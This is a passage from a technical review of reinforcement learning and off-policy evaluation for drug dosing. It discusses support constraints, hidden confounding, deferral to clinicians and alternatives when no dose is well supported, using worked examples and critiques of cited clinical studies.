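A learned policy can have a much larger effective sample size if it leaves most decisions to clinicians. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid from the body. Using records of emergency admissions to a Michigan hospital in which the patient needed oxygen, they trained the policy on 29,765 stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. The policy decides each day only whether to give a diuretic, so the study did not examine dosing.

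Their procedure, PROP-RL, sorted patients' daily conditions into 60 states and combined batch-constrained Q-learning with a pessimistic model that discourages uncertain choices. In 36 states, giving or withholding the drug seemed to make little difference to survival, so the policy left the decision to clinicians. In 22 states, it recommended what most clinicians chose. In the other two, it always recommended the drug, which clinicians gave about a third of the time.

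The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half of the 6,805 stays in the test set. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, which would mean about 35 fewer deaths. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.03, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which narrowly includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two unusual states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550.

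Lee, Tang and colleagues also used their method to estimate mortality under the clinicians' own policy, and the result, 6.2%, matched the recorded figure. This check can reveal a poor model of what clinicians do, but not hidden confounding.

Confounding is a concern in the two unusual states. Patients there were older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which may be why clinicians hesitated to give a diuretic. The reweighting assumes that everyone in a state had the same chance of treatment. If clinicians gave the drug to the stronger patients within each state, the drug would appear to save lives even if it had no effect.

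The researchers then repeated the process without leaving any decisions to clinicians, but kept the restrictions on rare and uncertain actions. Even with these restrictions, no version of the policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, so they couldn't reliably evaluate any of them.

### When the result depends on a model

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a policy called GLUCOSE to recommend hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. High blood glucose is associated with infections and kidney injury, but too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose. They used conservative Q-learning and capped doses at 10 units an hour, which clinicians exceeded in 2.29% of doses. The cap is the same for every patient, so a dose within it could still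 be one that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients.

The researchers estimated the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation and did not report an effective sample size.

| Test data | GLUCOSE | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 920 patients from the training hospital | 0.00 | −1.29 | 1.29 |
| 649 patients from other hospitals | −0.63 | −1.02 | 0.39 |

The advantage was less than a third as large at other hospitals. Differences between hospitals may explain part of this, but the first result is also likely to be inflated by the optimizer's curse, because the researchers trained 200 models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on the same 920 test patients. The second result avoids that problem but comes from a small part of the available data. The researchers left another 4,838 patients out of the main test because their records of insulin or other drug doses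 were unclear.

The way the reward is defined also helps GLUCOSE. Desman and colleagues define good control as a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL, but the reward is highest only between 140 and 180 and falls steadily below 140. A level of 100 mg/dL scores about −0.49, the same as 203 mg/dL, even though only the first counts as good control. GLUCOSE and clinicians disagreed most near 140 mg/dL, where clinicians gave about 6 units and GLUCOSE recommended fewer than 2. Part of GLUCOSE's estimated advantage may therefore come from aiming for a higher glucose level than the clinicians did.

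Desman and colleagues also found that patients spent the most time in the 70 to 180 range when their insulin doses were close to GLUCOSE's recommendations. This is weak evidence that the recommendations help, as is the lower mortality among patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. Patients with stable glucose need little insulin, so clinicians are likely to give them doses close to GLUCOSE's recommendations, and these patients would probably have done well anyway.

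The study also compared GLUCOSE's doses with hourly doses that two endocrinologists chose for 20 patients after seeing their complete records, including what happened later. In the training hospital, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.90 units on average, compared with 1.97 for the doses the patients received. In the other hospitals, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24. Senior intensive-care doctors came closer than GLUCOSE in both groups, at 0.82 and 1.58 units, but the differences were not statistically significant and these doctors had also seen the complete records. Other specialists, who did not know the source of each set of doses, rated GLUCOSE's as at least as safe and effective as the clinicians'. These reviews suggest that experts find GLUCOSE's doses reasonable, but not that patients would do better on them.

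Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used similar methods for glucocorticoids, steroids that reduce inflammation but can weaken the body's defence against infection. Their policy chooses one of ten daily dose levels. They trained it with conservative Q-learning on records from 3,070 patients at one hospital and tested it on held-out patients and on 372 patients from other hospitals. Using fitted Q-evaluation, they estimated the policy's value at 1.94 for the held-out patients, compared with 1.84 for clinicians, and at 1.82 for patients at the other hospitals, compared with 1.71 for clinicians. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either comparison.

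However, the values are implausibly high. Survival earned a reward of 1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients in the main dataset died, so the average reward from survival alone is about 0.23. A second version of the reward added small amounts when organ function or high glucose improved. Even then, a survivor whose organ-failure score fell from the median of 6 to 0, and whose glucose was never high, would earn at most 1.15. An average of 1.84 for clinicians is hard to reconcile with these figures. If the model overestimates clinicians' results that much, a difference of 0.1 between two policies means little, even if the confidence intervals are narrow.

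Zhang, Liang and colleagues included only patients with a record of receiving glucocorticoids, but their policy recommends these drugs less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day at the other hospitals, it recommended them for 21.5% of patients, while clinicians gave them to 46.5%. Days without the drugs are common in the data, but patients who never received them are missing. Patients who started late also had to survive long enough to start, which can make delay look safer than it is. A support constraint applied to each day separately would not detect either problem.

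### Whether agreement between four estimates is good evidence

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, trained a policy for dosing two anaesthetic drugs on 614 treatment episodes in burn patients aged 65 or over. The policy combines conservative Q-learning with fixed dose ceilings and makes no recommendation when its confidence is low. They evaluated it with four methods and divided each result by the value of a policy that imitates clinicians.

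| Evaluation method | Value relative to imitation |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 1.289 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.274 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 1.261 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 1.243 |

The methods can agree without the policy being better, as the 500-patient example shows. Yuan and colleagues argue that agreement reflects "genuine policy superiority" because the methods rely on different assumptions. But in the example, both kinds of importance sampling give "always 10 mg" a value of 70. Fitted Q-evaluation also gives 70 if the model uses the observed mean for each dose. The doubly robust correction is then zero, so that estimate is 70 too.

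The average outcome in the records is 59.2, so all four methods estimate a relative value of 1.18. The policy's true relative value is 0.85, which means patients would do worse. All four methods use the same two patients, who happened to do well. Agreement between the methods can rule out a mistake that affects only one of them, such as a badly shaped outcome model, but not an error in the data they share.

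The burn study may have an error of this kind. Patients who received ketamine as well as propofol had less inflammation at the start, and 6.9% of them died in intensive care, compared with 12.1% of those on propofol alone. Yuan and colleagues adjusted their comparisons for recorded differences between the groups, but they acknowledge that doctors may have chosen ketamine for patients who seemed more stable in unrecorded ways. This would make ketamine look better than it is in all four estimates, and the policy recommends adding it. They also acknowledge that they can't verify the overlap these methods assume from the records, and the main text does not give an effective sample size.

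Their clinical results are even less direct, because they come from running the policy in a model learned from patient records. In that model, the share of patients needing drugs to raise their blood pressure fell from 27.0% to 18.4%, and blood pressure stayed in the target range 71.8% of the time instead of 62.3%. The paper also describes the same 614 episodes as training data in one place and validation data in another, so it is unclear how independent the test was.

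The experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives little evidence on whether conservative learning made the policy safer. Their "unconstrained" comparison policy also used conservative Q-learning and lacked only the dose ceilings. It exceeded those ceilings 4.2% of the time. The full system never did, because it reduces any dose above a ceiling before recommending it. Testing the effect of conservative learning would require a comparison policy trained without it.

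### Matched patients and simulators

Another way to evaluate a policy is to predict what would happen to each patient step by step. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, do this with records of 10,739 periods of mechanical ventilation. They predict a patient's condition four hours later by averaging what happened next to similar patients on similar ventilator settings, giving closer matches more weight, and then repeat the step from the predicted condition. Clinicians can see how blood oxygen is predicted to change and how often a policy would choose aggressive settings, which is easier to judge than a single value.

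This method still needs similar patients, but clinicians had used only 164 of the 196 possible combinations of settings. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so errors can accumulate. The formula also adds a constant to the sum of the weights, which pulls a prediction towards zero when there are few close matches.

A simulator lets researchers run any policy and measure its value directly. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulators of sepsis and dangerously low blood pressure in *MedGym*. They note that earlier medical simulators such as EpiCare and ICU-Sepsis advance in fixed time steps, although doctors measure and treat patients at irregular times. MedGym can predict a patient's condition after any interval. It combines simple equations from physiology with a neural network that learns from patient data how real patients differ from what the equations predict.

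Researchers can use MedGym to generate records under a known policy, train offline methods on them and then test the learned policies in the same simulator. Wang, Kawano and colleagues include deep Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and a version that adds a further penalty for poorly supported states and actions. They report that performance depends on when treatment is given and how personalised it is. Besides total reward, they measure safety throughout the simulated treatment, using blood lactate in the sepsis version.

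The simulator also has an overlap problem. Each patient-specific model is fitted to the records of one patient, who received only a few of the possible treatments. Its predictions for other treatments depend on the physiological equations and on how the neural network extrapolates. A policy could therefore score well because of an error in the simulator, as it could with a model fitted to hospital records. Simulators are useful for comparing learning methods because every method can be tested on the same artificial patients, but success in a simulator doesn't establish that a dose is safe for real patients.

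### Prospective trials

Only a prospective study, which follows patients after the policy has started making recommendations, can show directly what happens to them. An early one, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Guangyu Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested a learned insulin policy on 16 hospital patients, with no control group. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but glucose often improves during a hospital stay, so the trial can't show how much of the fall was due to the policy. It also can't show what a support constraint would add, because all the patients were on the same system.

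The insulin, diuretic, burn and steroid studies are all retrospective, and their authors call for prospective tests before clinical use. Desman and colleagues propose starting with a silent deployment, in which the system makes recommendations that clinicians don't see. This would show how often the policy departs from current practice and whether it works with live hospital data, but not whether following it helps patients.

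If the diuretic policy really reduced mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, a randomised trial would need more than 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of insulin dosing could be much smaller, because every patient has many glucose readings within a day.

No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether a support constraint makes a learned dosing policy safer or more effective. A trial comparing a restricted policy with usual care would show whether the whole system helps, but not how much the restriction contributes. Measuring that would require another group treated under a less restricted policy, which would be hard to justify if clinicians had good reason to avoid the extra doses it allowed.

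## What to do when no dose is well supported

A minimum of 30 patients per dose leaves 2, 4 and 6 mg available in the 500-patient example, but it rules out every dose in the rare genetic group described earlier, which has only four patients on record. A patient from that group still needs a dose. Methods that keep clinicians' probabilities for rare actions would default to usual care, but four records are hardly enough to show what usual care is. Each alternative below replaces the missing data with a different assumption.

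### Referring the patient to a clinician

Gutman and colleagues' system makes no recommendation and refers the patient to a clinician if the patient's estimated chance of receiving a treatment is too close to 0 or 1, or if the plausible effects range from benefit to harm. They tried this on hospital patients with heart failure and a new kidney injury, whose doctors must decide whether to lower the dose of a diuretic. The estimated chance of keeping or raising the dose had to lie between 0.21 and 0.9. Of the 530 test cases, 461 met this condition and the other 69 would be referred to a clinician.

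Gutman and colleagues argue that these referrals have little downside, because clinicians nearly always treat such patients the same way and don't need advice. This is convincing when clinicians agree because of a clear guideline, but less so for the rare genetic group, whose clinician may never have seen a similar patient. To estimate the value of a policy that refers some patients, Gutman and colleagues use those patients' recorded outcomes, which assumes that clinicians will keep treating such patients as before.

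In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let a policy abstain for a different reason. With two treatments and outcomes between 0 and 1, abstaining earns the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus, p. The better treatment exceeds that average by half the difference between the two, so abstaining earns more whenever the difference is below 2p. In the 500-patient example, the observed means at 4 and 6 mg are 60 and 63, with an average of 61.5. Abstaining earns 63.5 with a bonus of 2 points, which is more than the 63 at 6 mg, but only 62.5 with a bonus of 1 point.

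Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the allowed policy with the highest reweighted value.
3. Collect all the allowed policies whose estimated values are too close to the highest to rule out.
4. Change each of these policies so that it abstains for any patient on whom it disagrees with the policy from step 2.
5. On the second half, choose the changed policy with the highest value, including the bonus.

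With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

regret ≤ C · [d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / (p · n · κ²)

Here C is a constant, d measures how varied the allowed policies are, and κ is a known lower limit on every patient's chance of each treatment. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound is proportional to 1/n, so quadrupling the number of patients cuts it to about a quarter. Without abstention, regret generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of patients halves it. Abstention improves the rate because the policy can skip close calls between treatments, which need the most data to settle.

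However, this regret counts the bonus as if patients received it. In a clinic, p represents how much better patients do when they are referred than when the choice between the treatments is random. If referral is no better than random choice, only the slower 1/√n guarantee remains.

The guarantee also assumes strict overlap. Lowering κ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound 100 times larger, and at κ = 0 there is no bound. The algorithm therefore abstains when near-optimal policies disagree, not because data are missing. It would recommend a rarely tried treatment if those policies all agreed on it, so a hospital would need a separate check on data support. Sawarni and colleagues leave continuous doses to future work.

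Another version follows the existing policy wherever the method would abstain. It adopts the resulting policy only if a test on separate records puts the lower confidence bound on the improvement above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, this kept the false approval rate at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more patients, it found improvements more often than the competing methods. With 500 or fewer, an ordinary learner that had to pass the same test did better.

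### Recommending a range of doses

Records may show that a range of doses is acceptable without showing which dose in it is best. An analyst can then recommend the range and let the clinician choose. Chen, Li and Yu (2022), in *Policy Learning for Optimal Individualized Dose Intervals*, define the range with a threshold S for a good outcome and a probability α. Every dose t in the interval must satisfy

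P(Y(t) > S | X = x) ≥ α

The method learns the interval by penalising two kinds of error. The penalty is α for a bad outcome at a dose inside the interval and 1 − α for a good outcome at a dose outside it. If a dose has a probability q of a good outcome, the average penalty is α(1 − q) for including it and (1 − α)q for excluding it. The penalty for including it is smaller exactly when q is above α.

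Under favourable conditions, the method's excess error shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/2), compared with about n^(−1/4) for an earlier method that estimates a single best dose. At these rates, halving that error takes four times as many patients instead of 16 times as many. Chen, Li and Yu attribute the faster rate to there being more patients with doses near an interval than near a single point.

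The method still assumes overlap. Suppose an outcome above 55 counts as good in the 500-patient example, α is 0.5 and outcomes are normally distributed. The observed means exceed 55 from 4 to 10 mg, so that would be the learned range. But the true mean at 10 mg is 50, and only about 40% of patients would have a good outcome at that dose. The analyst has to remove the doses with little support first, which leaves a range of 4 to 6 mg.

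Chen, Li and Yu applied their method to 8,126 people with diabetes, most of them over 60. For each person, they learned an upper limit for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Below that limit, diabetes-related hospitalisation in the next 90 days was less likely than not. Most patients' HbA1c was between 5.5% and 7.5%, while most of the learned limits were between 6.5% and 8%. The researchers take this as a sign that some patients' blood sugar is controlled more tightly than it needs to be.

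Three methods that first modelled the outcome did worse, setting the limit at 10%, the top of the search range, for 30% to 70% of patients. When the researchers lowered the top of the range to 9%, many of the limits moved to 9%. An analyst should be suspicious of any recommended range that ends where the search ended.

The study is a proof of concept, and its authors want randomised trials before anyone uses such intervals. Its standard is also very lenient, since it allows a chance of hospitalisation just under one half. HbA1c is a result of treatment, so clinicians can't set it directly.

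### Asking about a small change

A hospital may only need to know what would happen if every patient's current dose were 10% lower, rather than the best dose for everyone. Lowering doses this way is an example of a modified treatment policy, which replaces each patient's actual dose T with a new dose, here 0.9T. The policy's value is E[Y(0.9T)]. Only the new doses need data support, and they are usually close to doses that similar patients received. In the rare genetic group, where the typical dose is 2 mg, the typical new dose would be 1.8 mg.

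In the 500-patient example, the change moves patients from 4 to 3.6 mg, from 6 to 5.4 mg and so on. Drawing straight lines between the observed means gives predictions for these doses. The 100 patients on 2 mg are a problem because they would move to 1.8 mg, and nobody took less than 2 mg.

Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, handle such cases without changing the question. They estimate outcomes as usual in a region with enough data. For each new dose outside that region, they take the estimate at the nearest point inside it and allow for an error of up to L times the distance to that point, where L limits how fast outcomes can change, as in Bertsimas and McCord's bias penalty. Suppose every dose is lowered by 10% and L = 5 points per mg. The outcome at 1.8 mg is then within 1 point of the 51 observed at 2 mg.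 Ignoring random error, the average for all 500 patients would be between 57.9 and 58.3, compared with 59.2 now. The reduction would probably do slight harm, and the ten patients on 8 and 10 mg have little influence on that conclusion.

In simulations that cut one of two exposures by 30%, Koo and colleagues found that a standard method's 95% intervals contained the true effect as little as 60% of the time. Larger samples didn't reliably help. Their own intervals contained it at least 95% of the time in every setting they report, but this depends on L being large enough. When L was a quarter of the correct value, coverage fell to 93% on average, and lower in some settings.

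They also studied pesticides and high blood pressure in 259 participants in a Californian study of mothers and children. When they lowered all seven classes of pesticide together by up to 20%, at least 97% of the new exposures stayed in the supported region. When they lowered only neonicotinoids, a quarter of the new exposures left the region at a 5% reduction and nearly half at 20%. The standard method found a benefit at every reduction in neonicotinoids, but the bounds excluded zero only for reductions below 5%. That result is tentative, because building the region from separate data, as the theory requires, made the intervals 4 to 28 times wider.

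If clinicians usually raise and lower two drugs together, patient records may support a recommendation to lower both by 10% but not to lower only one.

**Incremental interventions** shift the chances of treatment instead of each patient's dose. With two treatments, an analyst might ask what would happen if the odds of receiving one of them doubled. A patient with a 20% chance would then have a 33% chance, while a patient with no chance would still have none. For a continuous dose, the new density is

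g(t | x) = e^(δt) · f(t, x) / ∫ e^(δu) · f(u, x) du

A negative δ favours lower doses and a positive δ higher ones. *Multivariate incremental effects for continuous treatments* (2026) extends this formula to several exposures at once and points out that no overlap assumption is needed, since g is zero wherever f is zero. For yes/no treatments given in combination, *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) multiplies the odds of each treatment by a chosen factor and otherwise keeps the mix of combinations as close as possible to the recorded mix.

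With δ = −0.2 per mg, the average dose in the 500-patient example falls from 4.3 to 3.8 mg, and the estimated mean outcome is 57.9. A larger shift can still give a poor estimate. *Difference-in-differences with stochastic policy shifts of a continuous treatment* (2025) explains that raising δ moves the density towards the top of the dose range. At δ = 1, 31% of patients would receive 10 mg, so nearly a third of the estimate would come from two people.

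The main weakness of both approaches is that they estimate effects for a whole population. A hospital could use the result to decide whether its doses are generally too high, but not to choose a dose for the next patient. An incremental intervention is also hard to carry out literally, because nobody can set the odds that a clinician will choose a given dose.

### Extrapolating with pharmacology

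Pharmacologists can predict the effects of untried doses from what they know about a drug. A pharmacokinetic model describes how the body absorbs and removes it, and a pharmacodynamic model describes what a given concentration does. The simplest pharmacokinetic rule for a steady dose is

average concentration = dose per day / clearance

where clearance measures how quickly the body removes the drug. If patients in the rare genetic group clear a drug half as fast as others, 3 mg gives them the same concentration as 6 mg gives everyone else. If 6 mg works best for other patients, 3 mg is a reasonable guess for this group, even if no such patient ever took it. The guess fails if their genes also make them more sensitive to the drug.

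*Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* (De Carlo, Tosca and Magni, 2025) applies this approach to givinostat, an experimental drug for a blood cancer in which the body makes too many blood cells. Too little of the drug leaves the counts high, and too much makes them dangerously low. A Q-learning program tried doses on virtual patients, including doses that would harm real people. The virtual patients came from an earlier model, fitted to clinical data, that predicts platelets, white cells and the share of red cells in the blood. The program usually chose a dose every 28 days, from seven levels between 50 and 200 mg a day, and could move only one level at a time once treatment had begun.

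They first trained one dosing rule for everybody, then a separate rule for each of 98 virtual patients. The table compares both approaches with the protocol proposed for a clinical trial, using the same 98 patients over eight months.

| Dosing rule | All three counts in range | At least one severe toxic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Trial protocol | 79% | 12% |
| One learned rule for all | 75% | 44% |
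| A learned rule for each patient | 93% | 0% |

The shared rule often caused harm because it started patients on 150 or 200 mg, while the protocol starts at 100 mg. In an earlier attempt, the reward dropped to zero whenever severe toxicity occurred, and the program chose doses too low to work. De Carlo and colleagues softened that penalty, which made the rule more effective but less safe. A pharmacological model can supply missing outcomes, but someone still has to decide how much toxicity to accept for a better response.

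The individual rules look excellent, but the test strongly favoured them because each rule was trained and tested on the same virtual patient, whose response the program could simulate exactly from the first day. A real patient's response has to be estimated from blood tests as treatment goes on, and the model will never fit perfectly. De Carlo and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for randomised trials. They know of only one such dosing system that researchers have validated outside simulations.

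Even a well-fitted model predicts only the effects included in its equations. A model that predicts only blood counts can't predict liver damage at a dose nobody has taken.

### Bounding the outcome and choosing cautiously

An analyst who doesn't trust any single prediction can calculate the best and worst outcomes consistent with the data, an approach called partial identification. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a part with overlap, which it estimates in the usual way, and a part without overlap, which it bounds.

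The weakest assumption is that outcomes lie within a known range. If outcomes range from 0 to 100 and a policy gives unsupported doses to 30% of patients, the bounds on its value are 30 points apart. Bounds this wide are rarely useful, so Khan and colleagues mainly assume smoothness, meaning that similar patients on the same treatment have similar expected outcomes.

Suppose patients over 75 received 4 mg of a drug, never 6 mg, and had an average outcome of 58. Patients aged 75 who received 6 mg had an average outcome of 62, and the average outcome at 6 mg changes by at most 1 point per year of age.

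| Age | Possible mean on 6 mg | Mean on 4 mg | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 60 to 64 | 58 | 6 mg |
| 82 | 55 to 69 | 58 | 4 mg |

For the 77-year-old, 6 mg is better than usual care even in the worst case. For the 82-year-old, 6 mg may well be better than usual care, but not in the worst case.

Monotonicity, the assumption that an outcome moves in only one direction as age or dose increases, can narrow the bounds. If older patients never do better on average than younger ones on the same dose, the mean for an 82-year-old on 6 mg is between 55 and 62. Assuming that outcomes always improve with dose is riskier, since most drugs become harmful at high enough doses. Monotonicity in dose is more plausible for a single measurement, such as the INR of a patient on warfarin.

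Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, turned the cautious choice into a general method. They collect every outcome function m that fits the data and the assumptions, then choose the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over m of V(π, m) ]

The existing policy has the same value under every m, because its outcomes are on record. The chosen policy therefore can't be worse than the existing one if the assumptions hold and random error is negligible. In the worked example, the cautious policy improved average outcomes by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible policy.

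Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a scoring system that helps judges in Wisconsin decide whom to release before trial. The data were too noisy to justify changing the system's overall recommendations. The researchers present keeping the existing recommendations as the safe result, but a hospital could likewise do a careful analysis and end up still giving usual care.

This approach suits treatments that follow a fixed rule, such as lowering a dose when kidney function falls below a cutoff, because such rules leave no overlap. If hospitals use different cutoffs, each hospital's records help fill the gaps in the others'. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) develops a method for such data. Its policy is no worse than the existing one, apart from errors that shrink to zero as the data grow, but it learns more slowly than methods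 that have full overlap. For a choice among several dose levels, *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) uses one part of the data to estimate bounds for every option and another part to learn a rule with the smallest worst-case loss.

The weak point is again the limit on how fast outcomes change, which no one can confirm from the records. If the limit in the example were 2 points a year instead of 1, the 77-year-old's worst case would be 58, no better than usual care.

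### Randomising among acceptable doses

Collecting new data is the only remedy that doesn't rely on an assumption about the missing outcomes. Khan and colleagues note that giving every option the same chance may be unethical or too expensive when some are undesirable. A hospital can instead randomise only among doses that its clinicians consider acceptable. Randomising removes confounding between those doses. It also means the treatment probabilities are known, which several of the guarantees described earlier require.

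In the 500-patient example, only eight people took 8 mg. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the true 6-point difference between 6 and 8 mg would need about 175 patients on each dose. If clinicians were uneasy about 8 mg, they could give it to one patient in five. The trial would then need about 545 patients in total instead of 350, but only 109 would take 8 mg.

For treatments with many decisions, a micro-randomised trial randomises each participant repeatedly. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) explains that overlap then holds by design, but estimates can still be unstable because the weights multiply over a long series of decisions. The paper therefore evaluates policies whose early decisions stay closer to the trial's own probabilities. This makes the estimates more stable but can't show the effect of a treatment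 that the trial never gave.

Trials are slow, and they don't suit rare types of patients. If four people in 10,000 have the rare genes, a hospital would have to see about 875,000 patients to recruit 350 who have them.

### Matching the option to the gap

The right choice depends on why the data are missing, which is seldom clear from the records. Gutman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about patients who almost always receive the same treatment, to find out whether the treatment decision is clear-cut or something is missing from the model.

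| Why data are missing | Option to consider first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is known to be harmful | Refer the patient or keep usual care | A trial would be unethical, and clinicians know what to avoid |
| Clinicians avoid the dose out of habit | Randomise among acceptable doses | There is no medical objection, and many patients could benefit |
| The dose is new | Pharmacological model, then a trial | The model can suggest which doses are worth testing |
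| Few patients are of this kind | Pharmacological model, checked by a specialist | A trial could not recruit enough people |
| A fixed rule decides who gets the dose | Bounds based on smoothness | Patients just either side of the cut-off are similar |
| Clinicians always change two drugs together | A small change to both drugs | Changing one alone creates untried combinations |
| Several doses have data, but too little to rank them | A range of doses | The clinician can choose within it |

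Some cases need a combination of options. For a patient in the rare genetic group, a specialist could start with a dose calculated from a pharmacological model, measure the drug's concentration and effect after a few days, and then adjust the dose. This works best for drugs like warfarin, where a blood test shows within days whether the dose is too high. It protects patients much less when the harm takes months to appear.

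## Which clinical hazards the constraint covers and which it misses

A support constraint stops a dosing system from recommending doses that few or no similar patients received. In the 500-patient example, it rules out 10 mg, which looked best only because two patients happened to do well. It doesn't prevent most of the other hazards hospitals face when using such a system, because in those cases the harmful dose appears in many patient records.

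### When sicker patients receive higher doses

Suppose 1,000 patients received either 4 or 6 mg of a drug. Half were severely ill, but doctors judged severity at the bedside and nobody recorded it. The doctors gave 6 mg to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others.

| | Patients on 4 mg | Mean outcome on 4 mg | Patients on 6 mg | Mean outcome on 6 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 400 | 70 | 100 | 74 |
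| Severely ill | 100 | 40 | 400 | 50 |
| Everyone | 500 | 64 | 500 | 54.8 |

The 6 mg dose is better for both kinds of patient, but the analyst sees only the last row, where it looks 9.2 points worse than 4 mg. Because 500 patients received each dose, the constraint allows both, and the system recommends 4 mg for everyone because it looks better. The average outcome would then be 55, compared with 59.4 under the doctors' own choices and 62 if everyone took 6 mg.

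A larger dataset wouldn't help. With 100,000 patients, random error would almost disappear, but 6 mg would still look about 9 points worse. Gutman and colleagues point out that uncertainty from hidden confounding does not shrink as the sample grows, but may shrink if the hospital starts recording the missing factor. Here, recording severity would be enough, because each combination of severity and dose has at least 100 patients.

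### Deferring when a hidden factor could change the answer

If the hospital can't record the missing factor, an analyst can ask how strong it would have to be to change the recommendation. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, use a common way of limiting its strength. Let e(x) be the chance of treatment given the recorded covariates, and e(x, u) the chance given the hidden factor u as well. They assume that

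1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

Λ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In the example, half of all patients received 6 mg, so the overall odds of receiving it were 1. The odds were 4 for severely ill patients and 1/4 for the others, so the true Λ is 4.

For any assumed Λ, the analyst can calculate the highest and lowest mean that each dose could have. The highest mean for 6 mg comes from giving as much weight as Λ allows to the patients who did well on it. The table assumes that patients with the same severity and dose all have the same outcome.

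| Assumed Λ | Possible mean on 4 mg | Possible mean on 6 mg | Effect of 6 mg instead of 4 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 54.8 | −9.2 |
| 2 | 61 to 65.5 | 53.6 to 57.2 | −11.9 to −3.8 |
| 4 | 55 to 66.3 | 53 to 62 | −13.3 to 7 |

As in Gutman and colleagues' system, a simple rule is to defer to the clinician whenever the range of possible effects includes zero. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) and *B-Learner* (2023) test this rule. In the example, the rule defers at Λ = 4, so the average for patients stays at the doctors' 59.4. But if the analyst assumes a Λ below about 2.7, the rule still recommends 4 mg.

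Ghoummaid and Shalit's method also learns where clinicians do well. It calculates the bounds with the B-Learner and gives each option a score, where lower is better. The score for recommending a treatment is the highest possible mean outcome on the other treatment minus the lowest possible mean outcome on the recommended one. The score for deferring to the clinician is the lowest possible mean outcome on the treatment the clinician did not choose minus the patient's recorded outcome. At Λ = 4, the average scores are 7 for 4 mg, 13.3 for 6 mg and −5.4 for deferring, so the method defers.

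In tests on ten simulated datasets, each with 2,000 training patients and a true Λ of about 12, the method did better than the simulated experts at every assumed Λ from about 1 to 55. Two earlier methods did so only near the true value. The method may not be as robust to a wrong Λ in other settings. In the example, assuming Λ = 2 gives a cost of −3.8 for 4 mg and −2.1 for deferring, so the method would recommend 4 mg, the worse dose.

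A second test used real data on premature infants with simulated outcomes and one hidden covariate. Ghoummaid and Shalit made the simulated expert choose perfectly whenever the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true for 59% of infants. The learned policy did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests it had learned to defer when the expert was reliable.

They also prove that the method's choice is at least as good as both the expert's and the simple rule's, provided the bounds contain the patient's own potential outcomes. However, the bounds are for average outcomes. At Λ = 4, the mean score on 6 mg lies between 53 and 62, but each patient in the example would score either 50 or 74 on that dose, both outside that range, so the theorem covers none of them.

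The deferral cost also depends on individual outcomes, which can be noisy. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the probability of deferral by how much the bounds for the treatments overlap.

Ghoummaid and Shalit's method chooses between two treatments, so it would need further work to handle continuous doses. Like Gutman and colleagues' evaluation, it assumes that clinicians will treat deferred patients as before, and it can't account for a new clinician with different habits. Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest that a hospital could choose Λ to reach a practical rate of deferral, but the number of cases clinicians have time for doesn't indicate how strong the hidden confounding is.

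Checking for hidden confounding doesn't replace checking data support. In *Quantifying Ignorance*, both poor overlap and hidden confounding mattered in deciding which infants' cases to defer.

### Harmful practice and incomplete outcomes

A dose can also be common because doctors were wrong about it. Doctors once gave short courses of high-dose steroids for septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this failed to improve survival and raised concerns about harm, and that researchers later turned to low doses. In records from a hospital that used the early regimens, high doses would easily have met the constraint, which would probably have excluded the low doses that trials later supported.

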